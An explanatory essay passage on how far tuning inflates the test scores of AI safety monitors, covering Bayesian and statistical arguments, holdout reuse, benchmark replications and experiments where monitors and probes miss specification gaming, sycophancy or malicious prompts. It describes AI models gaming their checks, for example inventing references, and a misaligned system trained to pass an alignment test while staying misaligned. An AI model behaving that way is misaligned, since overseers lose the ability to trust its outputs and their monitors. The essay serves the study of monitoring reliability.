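Roger White's version comes closest to defending premise 3. Someone may have chosen a theory that fits the data because they designed it to fit, or because they are good at finding true theories. White argues that once we know they designed it to fit, the fit is no longer evidence of whether they are good at finding true ones. The tuning likewise seems to explain the monitor's score completely, but both kinds of explanation can be true at once. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, makes this point against a related argument about theories, drawing on Peter Lipton. A monitor may pass because its builder tuned it, and the tuning may have worked by teaching it to recognise misbehaviour. The score is uninformative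 only if tuning would have produced it just as easily without teaching the monitor to do so.

Lipton argues that prediction counts for more than accommodation because accommodation tempts people to fudge. Eighteenth-century chemists who believed that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston had to explain why some things gain weight when they burn. Some suggested that phlogiston has negative weight, which fitted the measurements but little else that people believed. Someone who spots a fudge like this doesn't need to know the theory's history. But Lipton thinks scientists are poor judges of their own fudges, so other people can use a theory's history as a warning of a fault they might not see.

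Knowing how a monitor was tuned is therefore more useful when the monitor is harder to inspect. Anyone who reads a monitor's prompt can notice a rule that exists only to get one test transcript right, but no one can read a fine-tuned model's weights that way, so the builder's record of the tuning may be the only warning.

Hitchcock and Sober make overfitting the key to the whole dispute. They suggest that accommodation is a faulty method only when it fails to guard against overfitting. Real data contain noise, so a curve that passes through every point has fitted the noise as well as the pattern and will do badly on new points. One safeguard is a formula due to the statistician Hirotugu Akaike, which estimates how well a model will predict new data:

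score = log P(data | best-fitting version of the model) − k

Here k is the number of adjustable quantities in the model. Suppose a model with 3 of them has a log probability of −100 and a model with 12 has −95. The second fits the data better, but the first has the higher score after subtracting k, −103 compared with −107.

Hitchcock and Sober's two imaginary scientists, Penny and Annie, end up with the same data. Penny builds her theory on the first part and correctly predicts the rest, while Annie sees all of it before she builds hers. If we can calculate Akaike's score for both theories, it makes no difference that Penny predicted some of the data and Annie didn't. If we can't, Penny's success is some evidence that she did not overfit.

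Penny's successful prediction favours her theory over Annie's only if two conditions hold. First, a scientist who avoided overfitting must be more likely to predict successfully than one who didn't, which seems safe to assume. Second, Penny, given her success, must be more likely than Annie to have avoided overfitting. This is less certain, because Annie may have been just as careful, and she had more data, which makes overfitting less of a danger. Likewise, a monitor carefully tuned on 10,000 cases could be better than one that was tuned on 200 and then passed a small fresh test.

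Akaike's formula also has limits as a safeguard. Douglas and Magnus point out that a complicated curve can pass for a simple one if someone fixes all but one of its adjustable quantities. A monitor's builder could do this by trying thousands of settings, fixing the best ones and describing the monitor as having one adjustable threshold. Counting adjustable quantities may also give the wrong answer for neural networks. *What is overfitting?* discusses the finding that models which fit noisy training data exactly do not always do badly on new data, and concludes that only special cases of overfitting are a problem.

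Machine-learning competitions use more practical safeguards. As Mayo describes them, contestants submit labels for a whole test set, but the public leaderboard shows their accuracy on only part of it. The organisers use the hidden part for the final ranking and limit the number of submissions. Jantzen thought that leaderboards still fail to test programs severely. The computer scientist Ben Recht was less worried. Recht's mathematical analysis suggests that contestants should be able to climb the leaderboard with models that do badly on the hidden data, but Recht reports that this doesn't happen in practice and doesn't know why. So finding out how often an unreliable monitor passes its test partly requires experiments.

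### The two effects of tuning

Some invented figures show how much depends on this. Suppose that before the test there is a 50% chance that the monitor is reliable. If nobody has tuned it to the test, let a reliable monitor pass with a probability of 0.9 and an unreliable one with a probability of 0.1. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a monitor which passes is reliable is

(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 90%

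If the builder tuned the monitor heavily, a reliable monitor might pass with a probability of 0.99 and an unreliable one with a probability of 0.9. A pass would then raise the chance that the monitor is reliable only slightly, to 52%. Premise 3 isn't strictly true of this monitor, but it is close enough to true that the argument's conclusion almost follows. If the builder took precautions against overfitting, the probabilities might be 0.95 and 0.3, and a pass would raise the chance to 76%. That is well short of 90%, but the pass is clearly still evidence that the monitor is reliable.

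It doesn't take anything exotic to raise an unreliable monitor's chances from 0.1 to 0.9. A builder who made 22 independent attempts, each with a 10% chance of passing by luck, would have about a 90% chance of at least one pass. Real attempts on the same test are not independent, which would slow the builder down, but builders also learn from the errors they see, which would speed things up. (How far tuning can actually inflate a score is a separate question with its own mathematics.)

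People tune monitors because it often makes them better, but the 50% chance of reliability we have assumed before the test ignores this. A builder who studies the missed cases may learn something about misbehaviour in general, even if the tuning also makes the test less able to tell good monitors from bad ones. Suppose heavy tuning raises the chance that the monitor is reliable to 70% before we look at the score. A pass then raises it to 72%, so the score is still as weak as evidence as it was before, but the monitor is more likely to be reliable.

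| How the builder made the monitor | Chance that it is reliable, before the score | After a pass |
|---|---|---|
| No tuning to this test | 50% | 90% |
| Heavy tuning that leaves the monitor no better | 50% | 52% |
| Heavy tuning that also improves it | 70% | 72% |
| Tuning with safeguards that leaves it no better | 50% | 76% |
| Tuning with safeguards that also improves it | 70% | 88% |

The last row nearly matches the untuned monitor. Heavy tuning could match it only if the tuning itself made about 89% of monitors reliable, and the person would then need some reason other than the score to believe that it had. Tuning can also make a monitor worse, for example by teaching it shortcuts that work only on the test cases. If tuning lowered the chance of a reliable monitor to 40%, a pass after heavy tuning would raise it only to 42%.

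Mayo's severity measures only one of these effects. If we define the severity of a pass as one minus the probability that an unreliable monitor would have passed, it is 0.9 without tuning, 0.7 with safeguards and 0.1 after heavy tuning. It would be 0.1 after heavy tuning even if the tuning had improved the monitor, because severity measures how well the test screens out unreliable monitors. Someone deciding how to respond to an alarm also needs to know how reliable this monitor is.

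### What a tuned score is still good for

Failing the test is strong evidence that a heavily tuned monitor is unreliable. On the figures above, the probability of failing after heavy tuning is 0.01 for a reliable monitor and 0.1 for an unreliable one. If the monitor had a 50% chance of being reliable before the test, a failure lowers that chance to about 9%, slightly below the 10% for an untuned monitor that fails. A builder can therefore still use the test to reject bad candidates, even after tuning them to pass it. The public will seldom hear of these failures, because builders are unlikely to advertise them.

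Developers may also have less reason to falsify a score they got by tuning. Dellsén argues that accommodation has an advantage over prediction because it gives scientists less reason to cheat. Scientists who have announced a prediction may want the data to agree with it, and some have made data up or left out awkward measurements. Scientists who are still building a hypothesis can change it to fit the data instead. In a review of surveys that Dellsén cites, about 2% of scientists admitted to fabricating, falsifying or modifying data, which is probably an underestimate. Data that a hypothesis accommodates are therefore more likely to be accurate, other things being equal, and more accurate data give the hypothesis more support. Dellsén accepts that prediction can have its own advantages in the same case.

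The builder of a monitor has similar temptations. A builder who openly tunes a monitor to a test can get a good score honestly, but one who promises a fresh test could drop the awkward cases, or look at them beforehand and still call the test fresh. Douglas and Magnus imagine a scientist who similarly gathers the evidence in secret, fits a theory to it and then announces the result as a prediction. The advantage that Dellsén describes disappears when people gather the data themselves, so a customer who runs the fresh test has no reason to prefer the tuned score.

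For everyone else, the advantage is real but small. If there were a 10% chance that the builder would report a pass on the fresh test regardless of the result, an untuned monitor that reportedly passed would have an 83% chance of being reliable, down from 90%. Even if the tuned score is certainly honest, the chance of faking would have to reach about 89% before the fresh result was as weak as evidence as a pass after heavy tuning.

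## How far tuning can inflate a test score

Tuning inflates a test score by fitting the monitor to chance features of the test cases. The possible inflation depends on how much information about those cases reaches the monitor. Choosing the best of a few finished candidates passes on very little, while training on the labelled cases can pass on all of it. For methods that pass on little information, probability theory sets a limit on the inflation, provided the test cases are independent random draws from the same source as the cases the monitor will later check.

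### The best of many candidates

Take first a single monitor that its builder finished before anyone drew the test cases. Let n be the number of misbehaviour cases in the test, and let the catch rate be the share of them that the monitor flags (one minus the miss rate). A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, limits the chance that the measured catch rate is wrong by τ or more:

P(error of at least τ) ≤ 2e^(−2τ²n)

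Now suppose the builder tests k monitors, all finished in advance, and keeps the best. The chance that at least one of the k measured rates is wrong by τ or more is no greater than the sum of the separate chances, which is at most 2k × e^(−2τ²n). Setting this equal to a small probability δ and solving for τ gives

τ = √(ln(2k/δ) ÷ (2n))

With probability at least 1 − δ, all k measured rates are within τ of their true values, so the winning monitor's rate is too. This holds whichever monitor wins, even if the candidates tend to make the same mistakes.

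With 500 misbehaviour cases and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the margin τ is 6.1 percentage points for one candidate, 9.1 for 100 and 11.4 for 10,000. It grows slowly because it depends on the number of candidates, k, only through its logarithm. Adding test cases has more effect, since quadrupling them halves the margin.

The typical inflation is smaller than the margin. Suppose all 100 candidates truly catch 80% of misbehaviour and make their mistakes independently. The standard deviation of each measured rate is then √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 500), or about 1.8 points. The highest of the 100 rates is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the true rate, so the best-scoring candidate appears to catch about 84.5%, an inflation of 4.5 points. Probes that differ only in their random starting numbers probably share many mistakes, which reduces the inflation. If the correlation between their measured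 rates were 0.75, the average inflation would be about 2.2 points.

Real candidates also differ in quality, so choosing the top scorer does some good. Suppose the true catch rates vary around 80% with a standard deviation that is also 1.8 points. The top scorer of 100 candidates will then score about 86.3% on average, but its true catch rate will average about 83.2%, so half of its lead over the average candidate is luck.

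The monitor in the running example missed 5% of 1,000 misbehaviour cases. If its builder had picked it as the best of 100 equally good monitors with independent mistakes, a 5% score would be typical when each monitor's true miss rate is about 7%. The probability of misbehaviour after an all-clear would then rise only from 0.05% to about 0.07%.

This kind of luck can't explain why a monitor that missed 5% of misbehaviour on its test misses 60% in use. If the test cases were like those in use, a builder would need more than 10³⁰⁰ independent attempts to get such a monitor down to 50 misses in 1,000. Almost certainly, either tuning fitted the monitor to details of the test cases or the cases in use are of a different kind. The last section gave an unreliable monitor a 10% chance of passing by luck, but on a test of this size, a monitor with that chance has a true miss rate of only about 6%.

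### Thresholds chosen on the test cases

Choosing an alarm threshold also means selecting among candidates, and medical researchers have measured how this affects a score. Researchers evaluating a diagnostic test often pick the cut-off that works best on their own patients, then report the test's accuracy on those same patients. They usually pick the cut-off that maximises the Youden index, which is sensitivity + specificity − 1, where sensitivity is one minus the miss rate and specificity is one minus the false-alarm rate.

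Leeflang, Moons and colleagues simulated studies that chose a diagnostic test's cutoff using the same data they used to measure its accuracy (*Bias in sensitivity and specificity caused by data-driven selection*, 2008). When the true sensitivity and specificity were both 84%, studies of 40 people gave estimates of about 90% for each, and studies of 200 people gave about 86%.

Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, found the same effect in real patient data. They pooled 100 studies of a nine-question depression questionnaire and treated the 44,503 participants as a whole population. The best cut-off was a score of 8 or higher, which caught 80.4% of people with major depression. They then drew 1,000 random samples of each of four sizes and selected the best cut-off for each sample. In samples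 of 100, these cut-offs ranged from 2 to 21.

| People in each sample | Sensitivity overstated, cut-off chosen on the sample | Sensitivity overstated, cut-off fixed at 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.4 points | −0.8 points |
| 200 | 4.9 points | 0.2 points |
| 500 | 2.2 points | 0.1 points |
| 1,000 | 1.8 points | −0.1 points |

Specificity stayed within 1 point of its true value throughout. Only about one participant in ten had depression, so a sample of 100 contained about ten people for measuring sensitivity and 90 for measuring specificity. Likewise, a monitor's test that contains few cases of misbehaviour will understate the miss rate more than the false-alarm rate, and the value of an all-clear depends mostly on the miss rate.

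Even the samples that yielded a cut-off of 8 overstated sensitivity on average, because a sample is more likely to yield a cut-off that happens to perform well on its own patients. A builder can therefore choose the right cut-off and still report too low a miss rate.

Tuning the threshold of a monitor with a continuous score carries much less risk than the formula implies. Such a monitor has infinitely many possible thresholds, which would make k infinite, but neighbouring thresholds give nearly identical verdicts. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality covers every threshold at once. With 500 misbehaviour cases, it gives the miss rate a margin of 6.1 points, the same as for a single monitor fixed in advance. The false-alarm rate has a separate margin that depends on the number of harmless cases.

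### When each result guides the next attempt

Builders seldom fix all their candidates in advance. They test one, change something based on its score and test again, which statisticians call adaptive reuse of the test. With 500 misbehaviour cases, the catch rate can take 501 values, so there are up to 501 possible second candidates, 501² possible third ones and 501¹⁰ possible eleventh ones. The formula has to allow for all of them, because nobody knew beforehand which ones the builders would test. Replacing k with 501¹⁰ gives a margin of about 26 points, compared with 7.8 for 11 candidates fixed in advance.

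The 26 points are a worst case, and a builder who honestly tries to improve a monitor will probably stay well below it. But exploiting the test on purpose is easy, because reversing the monitor's verdict on one test case and seeing whether the score rises or falls reveals that case's label. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, point out that nearly all of a dataset can be reconstructed with a number of questions proportional to its size. Those questions can all be fixed in advance, because a single further question based on the answers is enough to inflate the score.

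Tuning can also inflate a score by accident. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues showed this with invented data in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). They generated 10,000 training examples and a holdout set of another 10,000 for an analyst to use for checking. Each example consisted of 10,000 random numbers and a random label, so no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50%.

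The analyst followed a procedure that looks careful. They found positions in the list of numbers that correlated with the label in the training examples, then kept only those whose correlation had the same sign in the holdout set and was at least one standard deviation in size in both sets. Of these, they took the 500 with the strongest training correlations and combined their votes to classify each example. The resulting classifier scored over 63% on both the training and holdout sets.

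Each of the 500 positions correlated slightly with the holdout labels by chance. One position alone would have been right on about 50.6% of the holdout examples, but all 500 combined were right on about 63%. With 10,000 examples, the margin of error is only 1.4 points for a classifier fixed in advance, but here the check on the holdout set had become part of the tuning.

Dwork and colleagues' remedy is a program called Thresholdout, which stands between the analyst and the holdout set. Applied to a monitor, it works like this:

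1. The builder can use the training cases freely but can't see the holdout cases. Thresholdout starts with a tolerance, such as 4 points, and a budget of, say, 10.
2. The builder submits a monitor, and Thresholdout calculates its accuracy on both sets.
3. Thresholdout compares the gap between the two figures with the tolerance, after adding a little random noise to the tolerance.
4. If the gap is smaller, Thresholdout returns the training accuracy. The builder learns only that the two figures roughly agree.
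5. If the gap is larger, Thresholdout returns the holdout accuracy with fresh noise added and takes 1 off the budget.
6. When the budget reaches zero, Thresholdout stops answering.

The noise comes from differential privacy, a method of publishing statistics about a group without revealing much about any one member. Here it hides the individual holdout cases, so the builder can't fit the monitor to them. A question normally uses some of the budget only if the monitor has overfitted the training cases, so a careful builder can ask many questions.

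With a tolerance of 4 points, Thresholdout stopped the random-label analyst from overfitting the holdout set. When the researchers made 20 of the 10,000 positions slightly informative, the analyst still found a good classifier. To guarantee 100 answers, each within 5 points of the truth, with 95% confidence and a budget of 10, the paper's theorem requires about 55 million holdout cases. Dwork and colleagues used looser settings in the experiment than their proof requires, so the support for Thresholdout on a test of ordinary size is mostly experimental.

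*The Generic Holdout* (Nakkiran and Błasiok, 2018) proposes a simpler method that gives a usable guarantee on smaller tests. The builder learns only whether each candidate passed or failed, and stops at the first pass. The builder therefore reaches an eleventh candidate only if the first ten failed, and could in principle have chosen it before any testing by assuming those failures. This makes k in the formula the number of attempts. On 500 misbehaviour cases, even 1,000 attempts give a margin of 10.3 percentage points. Measuring the passing candidate's miss rate more precisely requires a separate set of cases.

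### Training on the test cases

If the builder trains the monitor on the test cases, there is no useful limit on how much its score can be inflated, because the monitor may simply store the labels. A bigger test doesn't help if the monitor can store the extra labels too. A training method that can fit any set of n labels needs at least 2ⁿ possible monitors to choose from, and with k = 2ⁿ the formula gives a limit of more than 58 points however large n is.

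A short addition to a prompt is enough to reach this range. If a language model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000⁵⁰ possible additions of 50 tokens, or two to three sentences. With 500 misbehaviour cases, the margin for the best of them is 76 points. A sensible sentence about what sabotage looks like won't inflate the score by nearly that much, because it applies to other cases too. But the formula gives it the same margin as a sentence that names the test transcripts.

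### Choosing by a test and training on it

The AI Alignment Forum post *validating against a misalignment detector is very different* argues that choosing a system by its test score differs from training it on the test in kind, not just in strength. The post's example is tests of whether an AI system is aligned, meaning roughly that it has the goals its developers intended, but the reasoning also applies to tests of monitors.

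Suppose that 10% of the training methods a developer might try produce an aligned system. The test passes 90% of aligned systems and 10% of misaligned ones, and a small change is enough to make a misaligned system pass. If the developer trains systems to pass, the misaligned ones will probably learn to pass while staying misaligned, and only about 10% of the systems that pass will be aligned. If the developer instead keeps the test until the end, throws away each system that fails and starts again with another method, the share is

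(0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 50%

The post compares this to looking for a French speaker to give money to. If you stop strangers in the street and ask them to translate a sentence, the first to succeed probably speaks French. If you instead put up a poster with the sentence and an offer of the money, people who speak no French will look up the translation.

The 50% follows from the assumptions, while the 10% is a guess about what training would do. The 50% also requires each new attempt to have an independent chance of success. One commenter objects that many methods might work if alignment is easy and almost none if it is hard. This objection also matters a great deal for monitors. In the last section, an untuned monitor had an even chance of being reliable, and passed with probability 0.9 if it was reliable and 0.1 if it wasn't. With those figures, if the builder draws new monitors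 whose reliability varies independently, the first one to pass has a 90% chance of being reliable, no matter how many failed before it.

Suppose that all the monitors come from one approach, which produces either only reliable monitors or only unreliable ones, and that the builder will make up to 22 attempts, enough to give even a bad approach about a 90% chance of a pass. Someone who knows only that a monitor eventually passed should raise the chance that it is reliable from 50% to 53%. For someone who also knows how many attempts failed, the chance is 90% if the first attempt passed, 50% if the second did, and only 10% if the third did. A builder who reports only the pass may therefore be withholding the most useful evidence.

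Ordinary tuning falls between blind redrawing and training. Builders use earlier scores to decide what to try next. The post acknowledges that this can overfit, though much less in practice than training does, and that selecting systems with a weak test achieves little. For example, if only 1% of systems are aligned and an aligned system is twice as likely to pass as a misaligned one, about 2% of those that pass will be aligned.

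A reply, *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, argues that some measures are worth training on and others worth holding back, because what developers leave out of training determines how well they can measure the result. A monitor's builder faces the same trade-off with labelled cases, since training on more of them may improve the monitor but leaves fewer to test it on.

### Public benchmarks after years of reuse

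Image recognition researchers tuned and compared their models on the same public images for about a decade, so their field has a long record of what reusing a test does in practice. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for two well-known benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could, including the image sources and the instructions to labellers, and then tested old and new models on the new images.

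Every model did worse, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The researchers divide such a fall into three parts:

- the adaptivity gap, which is the amount by which tuning to the old test flattered the score
- the distribution gap, which comes from differences between the old and new sources of images
- the generalisation gap, which is luck in drawing the new images, worth about 1 point either way for 10,000 of them

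The later models lost the least accuracy on the new images, even though their builders had had the most opportunity to tune them to the old ones, which suggests that adaptivity was not the main cause. The best CIFAR-10 model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while an old-fashioned one fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. Each point of progress on the old test corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 on the new ImageNet ones, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. An earlier study of CIFAR-10 alone, *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), had found the same pattern. Recht and colleagues attributed the losses to slightly harder images. When they kept only the easiest images they had collected, the ImageNet scores returned almost exactly to their old levels.

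This is good evidence that a test can still be useful for comparing models after years of reuse, but the error rates themselves are less reliable. The best CIFAR-10 model's error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%. If a monitor's miss rate rose by the same factor, the risk after an all-clear would nearly triple too.

Monitors' tests are also much smaller than ImageNet. For the best of 1,000 models fixed in advance, the margin is about 1 point on the 50,000 ImageNet images that researchers usually used, but 10.3 points on 500 cases of misbehaviour. Small tests can also get heavy use. ARC Prize, which runs a benchmark of abstract puzzles, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 hidden tasks by 2024, according to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026). Even if nobody had used one score to guide the next attempt, the formula would allow about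 25 points of inflation.

Determined tuning can distort a competition's ranking, though not always badly. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a contest to detect signs of the Higgs boson, with close to 2,000 participants. One team openly adjusted its settings, partly by automatic means, to improve its public score. It led the public leaderboard but finished eighth on the hidden data, which was still one of the best results in the contest.

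There is less evidence for language. *MS MARCO* (2021) examined a leaderboard for systems that rank documents in answer to search queries. The system that came first on 5,793 public queries came third or fourth on average on 45 private ones, depending on the measure. That drop is mild, and 45 queries are too few to say much about its cause. The systems also predate the language models now used as monitors. These models may learn a public test in another way, because its cases can appear in their training text.

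### What the margins assume

A test may contain fewer independent cases than transcripts. If 500 staged transcripts of sabotage come from only ten scenarios, and the monitor catches either all or none of the transcripts from each scenario, the test has only ten independent cases. The margin for one monitor fixed in advance is then 43 points instead of 6.1.

More scenarios would narrow that margin but would not account for distribution shift, a difference between the cases in the test and those in use. Every margin here, like the guarantees for Thresholdout and pass-or-fail testing, applies only to new cases from the same source as the test. Recht and colleagues used the same source and followed the original procedure step by step, and the ImageNet models still lost 11 to 14 points. The change is much larger when a monitor tested on staged sabotage starts watching agents that nobody has told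 to misbehave.

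## How tuned monitors did on cases they had not seen

No formula predicts how much a monitor's performance will fall when new cases come from a different source than its test cases, so the evidence has to come from experiments. In all of these experiments, the test cases were kept out of training.

### The same model before and after training

Yang and colleagues tested one model on their benchmark, AutoMonitor-Bench, before and after fine-tuning. The benchmark pairs each of 1,505 cases of misbehaviour with a harmless response to the same request. Some of the misbehaviour is a plain safety violation, such as code with a security hole. Some is sycophancy, in which a model gives up a correct answer because its prompt contains a hint towards a wrong one. The rest is specification gaming, in which a model exploits a loophole in how its work will be judged, for example by making up references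 when it can tell from the prompt that the checker doesn't verify them.

Examples of specification gaming are hard to collect, while examples of the other kinds of misbehavior are fairly easy to produce in bulk. The researchers assembled 153,581 training cases of safety violations and sycophancy, and none of specification gaming. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, on the whole collection and separately on each of its five parts. The table gives some of the results for code.

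| Training cases | Misses on insecure code | False alarms on secure code | Misses on gaming in code | False alarms on honest code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 29% | 49% | 35% |
| Safety violations in code | 0% | 3% | 86% | 6% |
| The whole collection | 0% | 2% | 70% | 7% |
| Sycophancy in question answering | 21% | 67% | 7% | 89% |

Training on safety violations in code removed nearly every error on new examples of insecure code. The likelihood ratio of an alarm rose from 1.4, which is almost worthless, to about 33. But on specification gaming, the same training raised the miss rate from 49% to 86%.

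The training did less damage than the miss rates alone suggest, because false alarms on honest code also fell, from 35% to 6%. The monitor had partly just become less likely to raise an alarm on any code. Its all-clear on these cases was already weak evidence before the training, with a likelihood ratio of 0.75, and became slightly weaker after it, with a ratio of 0.91. At a base rate of 1%, an all-clear would have lowered the probability of gaming to 0.76% before the training and to 0.92% after it. Training on the whole collection did no harm by this measure, since the all-clear's ratio stayed at 0.75 and the alarm's rose from 1.5 to 4.3.

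The main risk is that someone will assume the score on familiar cases also holds for unfamiliar ones. A person who saw only the result on insecure code, with no misses and 3% false alarms, would treat an all-clear as almost conclusive, even though an all-clear on a gaming case is almost no evidence of good behaviour. The untuned model did badly on both kinds of case, so its scores would not have misled anyone. The running example assumed that an overfitted monitor misses 60% of misbehaviour, which seems reasonable compared with 70% and 86%.

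Training on sycophancy in question answering had the opposite effect. The resulting monitor missed only 7% of the gaming in code but also flagged 89% of the honest code, so an alarm had a likelihood ratio of just 1.04. Its false-alarm rate ranged from 64% to 93% across the six parts of the benchmark and was 66% even on the part that matched its training.

Rewriting a prompt can also reduce one kind of error while increasing the other. When the researchers added a few labelled examples to the prompt of GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, its overall miss rate fell from 36% to 18%, but its false-alarm rate rose from 32% to 48%. A lower miss rate alone is not enough to show that tuning has improved a monitor.

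The researchers repeated the fine-tuning on Qwen3-8B, a model twice the size. Training on safety violations in code again nearly eliminated misses on insecure code and raised misses on gaming in code, this time from 43% to 90%. After training on the whole collection, the miss rate was 78%. The high false-alarm rate after sycophancy training was less consistent, ranging from 18% to 79%. The failure on gaming is therefore a more dependable finding than the false alarms.

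Both experiments have limits. The benchmark holds only about 150 cases of gaming in code, which gives each miss rate a margin of about 11 points by the last section's formula. The researchers also used a single random seed, so another training run might have given somewhat different results. They provoked the gaming with prompts that contained deliberate loopholes so that they could verify the labels, and accepted that this would make the cases less natural. The monitors also answer only yes or no, so nobody can adjust their thresholds afterwards to see how much of the change came from caution and how much from lost ability.

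### Leaving out one dataset at a time

A monitor that gives each case a score can be tested without choosing a threshold. The usual measure is AUC, the area under the curve that plots the share of misbehaviour caught against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Suppose two bad cases score 9 and 6 and two harmless ones score 7 and 2. There are four ways to pair a bad case with a harmless one, and the bad case scores higher in all but the pair 6 and 7, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 on average and a perfect ranking gives 1.

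*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) used AUC to compare two ways of testing linear probes that look for prompts meant to misuse or hijack a model. The data came from 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts in all, 47% of them malicious. The first way, ordinary cross-validation, shuffles all the prompts together, splits them into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has served as the test. Every test prompt is new to the probe, but the probe was trained on thousands of others from the same dataset.

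Leave-one-dataset-out testing trains the probe on every dataset except one and tests it on the missing one, repeating this for each dataset. On Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, the AUC was 0.996 under cross-validation and 0.912 with a dataset left out, so the share of pairs ranked in the wrong order rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Across four models of different sizes, the AUC was 8.0 to 16.5 points higher under cross-validation than with a dataset left out. Six of the datasets came with official test sets, and the AUC on those was 0.997. Testing on them did not reveal the drop, because they came from the same sources as the training data.

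Error rates show more clearly what a drop in AUC can mean for someone reading the monitor's verdicts. A probe trained with some of the harmless office emails in a dataset from the company Enron wrongly flagged 0.8% of the others, while a probe trained without any of them wrongly flagged 17.4%. On a dataset of only malicious prompts, the miss rate rose from 0.5% to 20.6% when those prompts were left out of training. These rates come from separate probes, but a single monitor with both of the higher error rates would have a likelihood ratio of about 4.6 for an alarm and 0.25 for an all-clear. Neither would count as strong evidence by the doctors' rule of thumb. With the error rates on familiar data, the ratios would have been about 124 and 0.005.

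Accuracy fell only from 97.9% to 96.7% on one dataset the probe had not seen, but from 94.5% to 69.1% on another. The losses were also hard to predict from one model to the next. With one dataset left out, a probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of that dataset's malicious prompts, while a probe on the smaller Qwen-3.5-2B caught none. Probes on both models had an AUC above 0.99 under cross-validation, so that score did not predict which one would fail.

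The AUC gap may be slightly exaggerated. Fomin pooled the scores of many probes, each trained with a different dataset left out, and a score of 0.7 from one probe may not mean the same as 0.7 from another. Pooling can therefore put cases scored by different probes in the wrong order, even if each probe ranks its own cases well. The losses on individual datasets don't have this problem.

Leaving out a single dataset may also be too easy a test, since a probe can learn from a similar dataset that remains. When Fomin left out entire categories of attack, accuracy fell by a further 2.6 points overall. On the two datasets of directly harmful requests, it fell from 71.1% to 44.6%, because the probe could no longer train on one before being tested on the other.

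### Shortcut features

One possible reason for these losses is that the probes rely on shortcuts, which are features that correlate with the right label in the training data but have little to do with misbehaviour. In Fomin's collection, 11 of the 17 datasets used in the main comparison each contained only malicious or only harmless prompts. A probe that recognised the layout of an Enron email could therefore mark it harmless regardless of its content. The datasets are also easy to tell apart, since a classifier trained to identify which dataset a prompt came from was right 96.6% of the time.

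To look for particular shortcuts, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a long list of features, nearly all of them zero for any one text. Ideally each feature stands for a single idea. Fomin then measured how much of a feature's weight in the classifier survived when a dataset was missing from training:

retention = smallest value of (weight with one dataset left out ÷ weight with all datasets)

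A feature that matters equally whichever dataset is missing has a retention near 1. Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. By that standard, 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features were shortcuts for Llama-3.1-8B, and 22 of 50 were for the larger Gemma-3-27B. The share of shortcuts depends strongly on the cut-off, ranging from 14% to 56% for cut-offs between 0.3 and 0.7.

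Some of the 14 features only identified a dataset. Six others were harder to spot because they appeared much more often in malicious prompts than in harmless ones, as a useful feature would. One of these six kept only 3% of its weight when one dataset was left out.

Removing all 14 shortcuts changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried the same information. Fomin doesn't claim that the shortcuts caused the gap. A broader attempt removed the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the datasets. Accuracy rose by 21.4 points on one dataset and fell by 34.4 on another; overall, it fell by 1.75 points. Some of the information that identifies the datasets probably also helps to distinguish malicious prompts from harmless ones, so removing it makes them harder to tell apart.

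In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on one dataset of harmful questions and one of harmless instructions. The probes were right more than 98% of the time on new prompts from those two datasets. On three other datasets, accuracy fell by 4 to 21 points for harmless prompts and by 56 to 99 points for harmful ones. (The paper's text gives the overall range as 15 to 99, but its table includes smaller losses.) One probe missed every prompt in HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests.

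Nine of the 14 probes flagged a smaller share of HarmBench, which contains only harmful prompts, than of the harmless dataset. On these two datasets, an alarm from any of those nine would have been evidence that the prompt was harmless. A threshold set too high could make a probe do well on harmless prompts and terribly on harmful ones, but it could not cause this reversal, because a probe that still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones would flag a larger share of the harmful ones wherever its threshold lay.

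Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of the prompts with harmless content while keeping the grammar and length the same. The probes still flagged between 63% and 92% of the results. When GPT-4o rephrased some of these harmless prompts so they no longer had the originals' form, the probes flagged at most 17%, and in one case none. The meaning was harmless both times, so the phrasing must have caused most of the false alarms. Vocabulary also mattered, as the probes wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process (which only means stopping a program).

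The word patterns also help to explain the high scores on familiar data. A much simpler classifier that only counted words and short phrases was right 84% to 100% of the time on the same kind of test. A monitor could therefore score near 100% on familiar data without being able to recognise harm.

These probes could learn the wrong thing unusually easily because each side of their training data came from a single dataset, so any consistent difference in style was enough to separate the two. Fomin's probes learnt from many datasets and generally held up better, which suggests that variety in training helps, although the measures differ too much for a direct comparison. In rephrasing the prompts, GPT-4o may also have changed more than the researchers intended, for instance by making them resemble the harmless training data.

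### Light and heavy tuning of prompts

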